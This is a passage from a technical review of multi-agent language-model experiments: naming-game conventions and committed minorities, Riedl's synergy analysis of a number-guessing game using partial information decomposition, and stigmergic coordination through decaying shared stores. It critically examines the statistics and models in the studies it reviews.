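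In a small group, the winning name can depend on early chance events that aren't encoded in any model's weights. Once the convention has formed, every agent's record shows it. Before then, the agents' combined memories might predict the winner better than any single memory does, but these experiments didn't test this.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a convention can be overturned. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only successes with one name, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the population.

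| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents, the population settled into a mixture of the two names. In all three Llama models, the name that usually wins from a fresh start was harder to overturn. Claude's thresholds were the same for both names, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that it has a collective bias for this pair. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

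Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, probably because they occasionally try M even when Q is working. After two successes with Q, they pick M about 1% of the time, but after two successes with M, they pick Q only about 0.1% of the time.

The thresholds in the table are not fully comparable across models. Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and each of their thresholds comes from three runs instead of ten. For the other models, a minority had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

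Newer models show the same dependence on the pair of names. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated thresholds for large populations choosing between words for emotions. For one pair in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 3% of the population was enough to overturn the weaker word, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 simulated agents met only their neighbours. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the median threshold was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they held the least connected ones.

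### Whether the models already knew the answer

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the models may be reproducing known results they have read about coordination games instead of organising themselves. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make this argument in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*.

Barrie and Törnberg gave the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it reminded them of, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that unusual names are unlikely to stop models from recognising the game.

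In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. In every response, the model assumed a single opponent. When models predicted convergence, they apparently meant that two players would settle on a choice and keep it. If agents in a population did this, different pairs would keep different names, and the population would not agree on one.

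The reply also argues that committed minorities could not overturn a convention if the models were following a fixed script. This argument is weaker, because an agent could follow a textbook rule and still respond to its partners. For example, if every ordinary agent copied its partner after a failure, a single committed agent would eventually convert everybody. The size of the thresholds is harder to explain this way, since Claude populations withstood four committed agents out of 24 for the whole test.

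Collective bias is the strongest evidence that the models aren't simply reciting their training text. Research on the naming game gives no reason to expect a group to settle on M rather than Q, and different models favour different names. Still, the reply doesn't show that the models' responses to their histories are independent of training text about coordination. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge a similar problem with human subjects, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. Each copy has these responses before it meets another agent, whatever their source, so the dispute doesn't affect whether the bias belongs to each copy.

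Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which by construction makes further matches more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the open question is how pairs with different names come to agree. The follow-up study on group size gives a better answer to the objection, because almost all of its simulated populations agreed without the rule. Its agents only add each new encounter to their memory and drop the oldest, and both names stay available throughout.

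### Other models, networks and mixed groups

Researchers outside the original group have obtained similar but less uniform results. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each agent had three neighbours. The agents showed no significant bias among the ten letters in 2,000 first choices. In networks made up of tight clusters, several names tended to coexist, and agents with longer memories settled into this division sooner.

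Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices fit a rule called fictitious play, in which an agent expects its next partner to choose each name as often as the partners in its recent memory did, and picks the most likely name. This helps explain why a few committed agents may have little effect. An agent that remembers four partners choosing Q and one choosing M will still pick Q.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used three small open models and a different procedure. One agent proposes a word, and the model decides only whether the other agent accepts it. If the other agent accepts, both discard all their other words, so Barrie and Törnberg's objection about the code applies more directly here. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Higher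 temperatures slowed agreement among 150 Llama agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents, which rejected many words they already had. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents accumulated about 30 words each and still hadn't agreed after 175,000 encounters.

In one case simulated by Passaro and colleagues, agreement depended on how the agents' memories were related. Large populations of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the researchers kept four neighbours per agent but reshuffled them before every encounter, the agents again failed to agree. The choice probabilities were the same in all three versions, so the difference came from the similar memories that fixed neighbours build up. This shows that relations between the agents' states can decide whether a convention forms, but not that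 those states jointly hold information that no single state contains.

Every naming-game population described here ran on a single model, so all its agents had the same dispositions. Mixed populations could behave differently. In the study of group size, populations running QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her" over "his", while those running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although their first choices were nearly identical. The closest evidence on mixed groups comes from *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words in which communities of agents had to name things. Communities that mixed four models formed shared names about as often as the best of those models did alone. But a session counted as successful if just two agents reported the same name afterwards, which is much weaker agreement than a convention across a whole population.

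## A guessing game that tests for information held only by the group

The naming-game experiments did not test whether the agents' memories jointly held information that no single memory held. Riedl ran this kind of test on groups of language models playing a simple guessing game.

### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among ten equally likely digits has about 3.3. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the average uncertainty about Y:

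I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before learning X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If a forecaster calls fair coin tosses correctly nine times in ten, 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so each forecast carries 0.53 bits about the toss. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent. It measures how much X helps predict Y, so a high value doesn't show that X causes Y.

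### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If two fair coin tosses set the bits, these four cases are equally likely:

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns that the first bit is 0 can rule out the last two rows, but the XOR is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning only the second bit doesn't help either. Each bit alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the XOR, while the two together carry 1 bit. The safe in the first section worked the same way, with digits instead of bits.

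Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate this kind of information from other kinds. Their method, partial information decomposition, divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundancy and Syn is synergy, as defined in the first section. Un₁ and Un₂ are the unique information that only the first or only the second source provides. With XOR, the whole bit is synergy. If both sources are copies of the target, the whole bit is redundancy, and if only the first source is a copy, the whole bit is unique to that source.

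Mutual information alone doesn't settle the four amounts. The first source's own information is Red + Un₁ and the second's is Red + Un₂, which gives three equations for four unknowns. They fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

Syn − Red = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

A system can have both redundancy and synergy. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), researchers used to treat them as mutually exclusive because an older measure, interaction information, is based on the difference between them. For example, suppose two agents each know the same random bit and also hold one private random bit. If the target consists of the common bit and the XOR of the private ones, there is one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, so the difference is zero.

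To separate the two, researchers have to define one of them, usually redundancy. For each possible outcome of Y, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then average the results. A simpler definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), uses the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

### Ten agents and a hidden total

In Riedl's experiment, each of ten agents proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and a program adds the numbers. The group wins if the total equals a hidden target. Otherwise every agent reads "too high" or "too low" and guesses again. Agents see this feedback and their own earlier guesses, but not the other agents' guesses or the size of the group.

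The game is hard because agents that all behave alike get stuck. Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents repeatedly halve the remaining range. They might all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. No whole number lies between 13 and 14, so identical agents can't reach 137. The group can win if seven agents guess 14 and three guess 13, but nobody can assign those roles. In earlier research by Goldstone and others, groups of people solved the game by developing different roles.

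Riedl tested each of three prompts on 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt also told agents to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Any complementary behaviour under that prompt is therefore partly a result of the instructions.

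### Three tests

An agent's state in these tests is its guess minus an equal share of the target, which is 13.7 in the example. Riedl sorts these values into two bins, high and low, and does the same with the group error V, which is the group's total minus the target.

The pairwise test uses partial information decomposition to measure synergy, with two agents' present states as the sources and their joint next state as the target. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs.

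The second test compares the whole group with its parts, using a score from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*:

S = I(V now; V next) − [ I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next) ]

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next one. The bracket adds up how well each agent's state predicts the group's next error. Suppose V is instead whether an even or odd number of agents are in the high bin. If this never changes but everything else is random, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If all ten agents are copies that never change and V is their common state, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive score is sufficient evidence of synergy. A negative score is inconclusive, because the bracket can count redundant information once for every agent.

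The triplet test asks whether three agents predict the group's next error better than the best two of them:

G = I(three agents now; V next) − highest I(two of the three now; V next)

Riedl also reports the first term by itself, as a measure of how closely the agents' behaviour is tied to the group's result.

### Two ways of shuffling the record

Short records can produce high scores by chance, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same game. A row shuffle exchanges the guesses among agents within each round, which preserves each round's total but breaks up each agent's series of guesses. A real score above the shuffled ones is therefore evidence of lasting differences between agents.

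Riedl describes the column shuffle, which disturbs the order in time, in two ways. In the main text, it preserves each agent's own pattern and breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them for all agents at once, which keeps the agents aligned and breaks up longer patterns. A score higher than those from the first kind of shuffle suggests a relation between agents, but a score higher than those from the second may only mean that individual agents follow patterns over time.

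Riedl tries to rule out the simpler explanations by removing steady trends from the guesses. In another check, he removes the behavior a group would show if each agent mechanically halved its range.

### What the tests found

The table gives the main results for each prompt. The p-values in the second and third rows come from tests of whether groups typically scored higher than shuffled games.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
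|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups with significant pairwise synergy (p < 0.05)** | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| **Whole-minus-parts score** | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| **Three agents predict the group's next error** | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| **Three agents predict more than the best pair** | Slightly (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

The first two rows support the claim that the groups contain synergy. But the third prompt, which aligned agents best with the group's result, also had the fewest groups with pairwise synergy, and three of its agents together predicted no more than the best pair. Riedl's explanation is that agents receive only a common signal, so they align with it instead of forming more complex relations with one another. Their behaviour is stable but largely redundant.

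A separate statistical test found lasting differences between agents in more groups when the agents had personas, and in still more groups with the third prompt. For example, one agent chose 8 to cover the lower end in case others picked 9 or 10. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

The whole-minus-parts effect is also small. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the typical shuffled score, the median was 0.073 bits, and more than a quarter of the groups were below zero. About 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

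### How the pooled and single-group results can both hold

Riedl combines the groups' p-values with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p across groups. If the results are due to chance alone, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each group adds 2 on average, so the sum for 600 groups should be about 1,200, give or take 50. If every group had a p-value of 0.2, no group would be significant by itself, but each would add 3.2, and the sum of about 1,930 would be far above what chance would produce.

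Many groups that lean slightly in the same direction can therefore give an extremely small pooled p-value, here below 10⁻¹⁶, even if hardly any group is significant on its own. The share of significant groups is a poor guide to the pooled result. For groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that share was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.

The GPT-4.1 results could come from a weak but real effect in many short games, or from a small error common to all the comparisons, such as shuffling that removes more than the relation between agents. Pooling makes the result look equally certain in both cases. The pooled test is therefore good evidence that real games differ from shuffled ones, but not that a typical group has detectable synergy or that synergy causes the difference.

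### Synergy, redundancy and success

A useful test would also help predict which groups win. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23% of the groups finished before the tenth round, so he weighted the remaining groups to compensate.

Neither quantity predicted success by itself, but their combination did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). The coefficient means that each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that redundancy keeps agents working towards the same goal, while synergy lets them contribute different things. This fits the game, where agents have to react to the same feedback without all making the same move. However, Riedl did not manipulate synergy directly, and his estimate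 of how much the third prompt improved success by raising synergy was only borderline significant (p = 0.053).

He also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, persona and thinking about others | Pooled pairwise test | Pooled whole-minus-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | p < 0.001 | p = 1.000 |
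| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

The pairwise result holds for every model, including the one whose groups lost about nine games in ten, so pairwise synergy isn't a sign of useful coordination. The whole-minus-parts result is less consistent. For Gemini, the pooled test was not significant, but a test on the corrected scores was highly significant under both persona prompts. In the three larger models, three agents predicted more than the best pair, which was not the case for GPT-4.1 under the third prompt.

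Qwen3 agents also often reasoned in circles when they learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, because they did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses in between. Riedl had to add an instruction for agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating.

### When the definition of redundancy decides the result

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. No definition can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them are mathematically incompatible.

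One disagreement about how to measure redundancy directly affects the pairwise test. If the two sources are independent random bits and the target is a copy of both, each source reveals a different one of the target's two bits, so intuitively both bits are unique. But Williams and Beer's definition compares only how much each source reveals. Each reveals one bit about every outcome, so the definition gives one bit of redundancy, no unique information and one bit of synergy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that this doesn't capture redundancy satisfactorily. Their alternative gives zero redundancy here, and therefore zero synergy.

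Riedl's pairwise test has the same form, because its target is the next state of both agents. If two unrelated agents each stayed in the bin they started in, and their states were random and independent, they would have one bit of synergy under Williams and Beer's definition, which Riedl uses. If the shuffle preserves each agent's own pattern, the shuffled games have the same false synergy and the comparison removes it. If the shuffle reorders blocks of rounds, as in the appendix, some of it could remain. The conclusion to draw from the 32% of groups with significant pairwise synergy therefore depends on which description of the column shuffle is correct.

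Riedl repeated the test with MMI, and 20% of groups were still significant. But MMI also gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy in the copying example, so it provides little protection against this error. For two sources, mutual information fixes the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a definition that raises redundancy raises synergy by the same amount. Riedl describes MMI as the more conservative choice because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but with two sources that tendency makes it less conservative.

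### Short records and arbitrary bins

Mutual information estimated from a short record is usually too high, because accidental patterns look like real ones. A standard approximation puts the average error at

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where a and b are the numbers of possible values of the two quantities and N is the number of observations. Two agents with two bins each have four joint states, and so does their joint future. After 15 observations, the estimated information between them is about 0.43 bits even if everything is random. A single agent's estimate is about 0.14 bits, so MMI would report almost 0.3 bits of synergy that doesn't exist.

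The whole-minus-parts score is biased downward instead, because it subtracts ten inflated terms from a single one. With 15 observations, it would be about 0.43 bits too low. Subtracting the shuffled score corrects for this but changes what a positive result means, because Rosas and colleagues' proof applies to the original score, which can be negative even when the corrected one is positive. Riedl reports one corrected score of 4.88, although the original score can't exceed 1 bit when V has two bins. The shuffled games must therefore have scored below −3.8, probably because that game was very short.

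Riedl takes further precautions, such as adding small artificial counts for combinations that never occurred. The whole-minus-parts result also holds with three bins instead of two. The pairwise result is less stable. With three bins and time trends removed, groups with the plain and persona prompts pass the test and those with the third prompt fail it (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead removes the behaviour of agents that mechanically halve their range, only groups with the third prompt pass (p = 0.025). He considers the second test stricter and thinks the first lacks statistical power. He may be right on both points, but the conclusion about which prompts produce synergy still reverses depending on the correction used.

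### Whether claims of emergence need this test

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for too many different things. Some mean that a group outperforms its members, others that parts of a neural network interact, and others that a person does better with an AI system than without one. Without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task.

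Riedl and Rosas apply this to a study of people answering questions with an AI system. People improved even on questions that the system could not answer alone, so the improvement did not come from information that only the system had. On questions that were also very hard for the person alone, redundancy must have been close to zero as well. They conclude that most of what remained was synergy, in which they include knowledge that the system merely drew out of the person. This is a reasonable use of the definition, though many readers would not call it emergence when a hint helps somebody remember an answer.

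Their best point is that better performance and synergy are separate things. A couple that divides up what to remember can recall more than either partner alone, even if each item is unique information in one partner's memory. The groups of Llama 3.1 8B had significant pairwise synergy but performed very poorly. Anyone who claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts should therefore specify whether they mean performance or synergy.

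It is more doubtful whether researchers should have to estimate the decomposition, and Riedl and Rosas do not require it. They accept simpler measures and offer the decomposition mainly as a framework for describing what those measures capture. They also acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy. Two researchers could therefore apply the same criterion to the same system and reach opposite conclusions. Even the AND of two random bits, which is 1 only if both are 1, has 0.5 bits of synergy under MMI and 0.31 under another definition of redundancy that Riedl and Rosas present.

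Their guidelines recommend checking results with a second definition of redundancy, from a different family, that can give a different result from the first. Riedl's pair of definitions doesn't meet that standard well, since both are wrong in the same way in the copying example. Riedl and Rosas also write that asking agents to think about others shifts groups towards synergy dominance. But in the original experiment, pairwise synergy was least common among groups given that prompt, and the prompt's clearest effect was alignment that Riedl himself calls redundant.

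### Whether the group uses the information

Combining two agents' states can improve a prediction even if nothing in the group combines them. Two coins on separate tables have an XOR, which is whether they show different faces, but it affects nothing unless somebody compares them. Rosas and colleagues call their theory one of causal emergence, but when they use observational data, by "causal" they mean only predictive power over time. Their score is also positive, at 0.58, for colliding patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

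In the guessing game, the program combines the agents' guesses and announces the result. Before the announcement, each agent's only information about the total is its own guess. Afterwards, every agent has the same announcement in its prompt. The group error, once sorted into high and low, is close to that announcement. So if the current error predicts the next one better than the separate guesses do, this may be because all the agents have read the announcement and are reacting to it. The tests don't account for this because they treat only an agent's guess as its state, not what it has read. This context is copied to every agent, so it is not held only by the group.

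An agent's next guess depends only on its own prompt and on chance. If its state included the whole prompt, the other agents' states would not help predict that guess, but predicting the next total would still require the states of all ten agents.

The best candidate for context that only the group holds is a division of roles, in which some agents tend to guess high and others low, in the right proportion, without any of them knowing the proportion. But synergy may be the wrong measure for it. Each agent's past guesses reveal its role, so much of the information about its next guess is unique to that agent.

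A more direct test would exchange half the members of two groups during play, when both groups have the same target and have received the same feedback so far. Every agent would keep its own history and habits, so only the combination would change. If the new groups do worse than the old ones, the fit between members was helping the old groups. Riedl's row shuffle makes a similar exchange, but only in the record of a finished game.

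## Agents that coordinate through traces and a shared store

In Riedl's guessing game, all ten agents reacted to an announcement that a program placed in their prompts. In stigmergy, agents produce the common information themselves by leaving marks in an external record. The record can remain after every agent that wrote it has forgotten its contents, so the group may hold context that none of its members has.

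### From termite nests to software

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term *stigmergy* in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest together although each worker seems to act alone. *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, describes his account, in which workers respond to the shape of the nest. When a worker meets a certain shape, it adds soil, and the new shape triggers the next action by the same worker or another one. Pillars start from soil pellets that workers drop at random. The pellets carry a scent, so a larger heap attracts more workers, who add to it. If there are too few builders, the scent fades before the next one passes and no pillar forms.

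Biologists still disagree about what the termites react to. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024), Facchini, Rathery and colleagues consider the evidence for a scent in the building material weak. They gave termites unscented pellets on a damp clay disc with two small pillars. The termites picked up pellets all over the disc but dropped them mainly at the tips of the pillars and along the disc's edge, where evaporation is strongest. A trace may therefore be just the shape of the unfinished work, rather than a signal one animal leaves for another.

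A partly built structure can also replace memory for an animal working alone. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, each of which triggers the next. When an experimenter made a hole in the neck of a partly built funnel, the wasp treated it like the nest hole that normally triggers building, and built a second funnel on top of the first. If wasps can't tell their own work from another's, one wasp could take over from another at any stage.

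A trail can outlast the marks that form it. The scent on an ant trail evaporates, but ants that follow the trail add more. On a short route to food, ants pass often enough to maintain the trail, while on a long one it may vanish between trips.

*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) uses Francis Heylighen's list of what stigmergy requires: an agent, a medium, a trace and a rule that links the trace to later actions. Software can supply all four. In *Societal Implicit Memory and his Speed on Tracking Extrema in Dynamic Environments*, Ramos, Fernandes and Rosa simulated ants that searched a changing mathematical landscape for its peaks and left artificial scent on it. The swarm followed about 65% of peaks that moved up to ten times faster than a single ant could move. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as everyday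 forms of stigmergy.

Traces can also reduce how much an agent has to store internally. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026), a Q-learner with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path to its goal got more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path.

### Private memory and traces in a grid world

In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Khushiyant (2025) compared private memory with traces left in the environment. Seven simulated agents spent 100 steps looking for food on a 15-by-15 grid. Agents with memory each kept up to 50 notes about food, danger, other agents and explored ground. The notes faded over time, with food notes losing 1.5% of their strength per step. Agents with traces could leave marks of the same four kinds in a cell and read the marks there. All the agents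 moved according to formulas whose weights Khushiyant had set beforehand, so they did not learn how to act.

The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Agents | Score | Food per agent | Grid explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 1,654 | 110 | 80% |
| Memory only | 1,564 | 104 | 78% |
| Random movement | 1,117 | 74 | 85% |
| Neither | 927 | 62 | 85% |
| Traces only | 910 | 61 | 90% |

Memory alone raised the score by 69%. Adding traces to memory raised it by another 6%, but the runs varied so much that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Traces without memory did not help, and Khushiyant concludes that traces work only when agents can interpret them.

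The design makes this result almost inevitable. When an agent reads a trace, it multiplies the strength of its own matching memory by a factor, so this rule has no effect on an agent without memories. Leaving aside each agent's own sensitivity to traces, the factor is at most 0.8 if one agent marked the cell, 1.3 if two did, and up to 2 if more did. Traces did lead agents without memories to explore more of the grid, but no published rule clearly makes an agent that reads a food trace move towards food.

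The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a trace is useless to an agent with no suitable response to it. That response doesn't have to depend on memories of past events. Termites respond to the nest without being taught, and the Q-learner in the study by Martin and colleagues learned to use the path based only on its current view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that learn to use a digital scent map, with each agent seeing only the part near it.

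Random movement beat agents without memory, whether or not they used traces. Khushiyant attributes this to agents without memory misreading old traces, for example by following them to food that is gone. But that doesn't explain why agents with neither memory nor traces did just as badly. A more likely cause is that the movement rules work poorly without memory.

### The critical density of 0.230

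Khushiyant also predicts how crowded a grid must be before traces sustain a collective memory. The prediction comes from two equations:

change in M = αkT − βM

change in T = ρM − μT

M is the average strength of memories, and T is the average strength of traces. ρ is the number of agents per cell, and each agent interacts with k = 3.5 others on average. Agents turn traces into memory at a rate α of 0.025. Memories fade at a rate β, which Khushiyant sets to 1, and traces fade at a rate μ of 0.20.

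Memories and traces keep each other going if each unit of memory produces at least one new unit, by way of traces, before it fades. The density at which this starts is

ρ = βμ / (αk) = 0.20 / 0.0875

Khushiyant gives the predicted threshold as 0.2286, rounded to 0.23, but this misplaces a decimal point. The quotient is 2.286, or more than two agents per cell. At a density of 0.23, each unit of memory would produce only a tenth of a new one, so by these equations the collective memory would die out. No simulation used a density above 0.30, so none reached the corrected threshold.

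Some threshold is still plausible, since termites also need enough builders. But the figure of 0.230 has no theoretical support, which matters because other researchers have begun to use the result. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026), a study of language-model agents that wrote to a public wiki, cites it as a quantitative prior.

### Whether the composite score favours traces

Khushiyant's score is the sum of the share of the grid explored, 15 times the food per agent, and 5 times a measure of coordination events. An agent appears to earn coordination points by moving in line with traces that at least two agents left. This rewards agents for using traces, whether or not the traces help. The coordination measure made no difference in the first experiment, because food accounts for more than 99% of every score.

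The experiments at higher densities are another matter. The table gives some of the results.

| Grid | Agents per cell | Food, memory | Food, traces | Score, memory | Score, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 0.049 | 52.4 | 29.2 | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 0.249 | 16.9 | 14.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.200 | 25.5 | 21.1 | 36.6 | 49.8 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.200 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 75.0 | 104.6 |
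| 50 × 50 | 0.250 | 22.6 | 19.7 | 77.1 | 103.6 |

These scores can't come from the stated formula. On the 30 × 30 grid, food alone would give the agents with memory 15 × 25.5, or about 382 points, but their reported score is 36.6. The agents with traces gathered less of the food they were supposed to collect at every density, yet they scored higher on the large grids. Their lead must come from exploration or coordination events, but Khushiyant lists neither separately for these runs, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

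The large grids don't show a crossover either, because traces already led at 0.20, the lowest density tested on them. Khushiyant nonetheless puts the crossover at a density of about 0.20 and calls this agreement with the theory to within 13%. On the small grid, memory's advantage in food shrank from 80% to 14% as the grid filled up, which shows that memory matters less in a crowd but not that traces become better.

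### Three language models and a store that decays

Language models can already respond to many traces because they can read. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), three language-model agents shared a text store for 100 cycles. The agents remembered nothing between cycles. Each agent's prompt described it as curious and creative, included the cycle number, and contained instructions to explore, play and continue its work. The agents could list the store's entries by name, read and write entries, and send messages. Each could write up to 5,000 characters per cycle.

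Jones and Hauert made the store decay. After each cycle, a program replaced some letters and digits at random, with a probability that depended on the age a of the text in cycles:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

This is about 3% after three cycles, 50% after ten and 95% after sixteen, when the program deleted the text. Messages decayed in the same way, so information could last longer than about 16 cycles only if an agent read it and rewrote it, much as ants renew a trail by using it.

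Five of the ten runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the other five used two copies of Kimi and one of Gemini. Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about the length of a novel. Jones and Hauert sort the runs into three groups by storage strategy.

| Strategy | Runs | How the agents stored text | Decayed share of the stored text they read | Share of new text never read |
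|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 4 | A few long entries that they kept adding to | 38–52% | 2–9% |
| Writers | 4 | New entries each cycle, labelled with its number | 5–18% | 5–31% |
| Explorers | 2 | Hundreds of entries with descriptive names | 20–41% | 36–43% |

Accumulators kept returning to the same entries, so much of what they read was old and damaged. Writers summarised the last cycle in a fixed set of entries and read them in the next, which kept the text fresh. Explorers often didn't open their entries and instead used the list of names as a memory, since the program left each name intact until it deleted the entry. In one of these runs, agents created 1,690 different names, some of them whole phrases.

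Both combinations of models produced all three strategies with the same prompts, so the strategy must have depended partly on what happened early in a run and remained in the store.

### Terms that outlasted their records

To find out whether anything lasted longer than the records, Jones and Hauert searched the stored text for names, capitalised phrases and invented words. They counted a term as persistent if agents used it at least ten times over 20 or more cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. They excluded any term that occurred in more than one run, because the models might tend to produce it generally.

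All ten runs contained persistent terms, such as "Ghost-Orchard", "Aura-Polis" and "Sentient Archive". Some names lasted almost a whole run and appeared in nearly every cycle. If an agent writes "Ghost-Orchard" in cycle 5, the program deletes that text around cycle 21. But if another agent reads it in cycle 12 and uses the name in a new entry, the name remains until about cycle 28. Repeated a few times, this reuse can keep the name in the store for the whole run, although no agent remembers it and the early records have been deleted.

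Not every term on the list is so distinctive. It also includes "User", "Earth", "Latin" and "Current State", which any long text might contain.

In a second test, Jones and Hauert looked at themes instead of words. They cut each run's text into 1,000-character pieces, converted each piece into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how often similar sequences of pieces recurred. Recurrences after more than 15 cycles were more common in each of the ten runs than in shuffled versions of its text.

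Shuffling is a weak comparison here. In some runs, the same kinds of entry appeared in the same order every cycle, such as an overview, a scene and a reflection. A model that used this order by default would score higher than the shuffled text even if it had read nothing from earlier cycles.

### Similar training as the simpler explanation

A name may return without any model having read it, because the models tend to invent it. Every cycle, the same models receive almost the same prompt, so if one of them often calls a character Lyra, the name can reappear in cycle 60 even if every record of it is gone. Barrie and Törnberg objected to the naming game on similar grounds, attributing apparent self-organisation to what models had learned in training.

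Jones and Hauert's data show that the models had such habits. Agents sometimes tried to open entries without first checking which ones existed. Claude and Kimi guessed names like "current_task", while Gemini guessed names like "dream_log". In all ten runs, agents also came to label entries with the cycle number, probably because the number was in the prompt. Since this convention arose in every run, it can be explained without transmission between agents.

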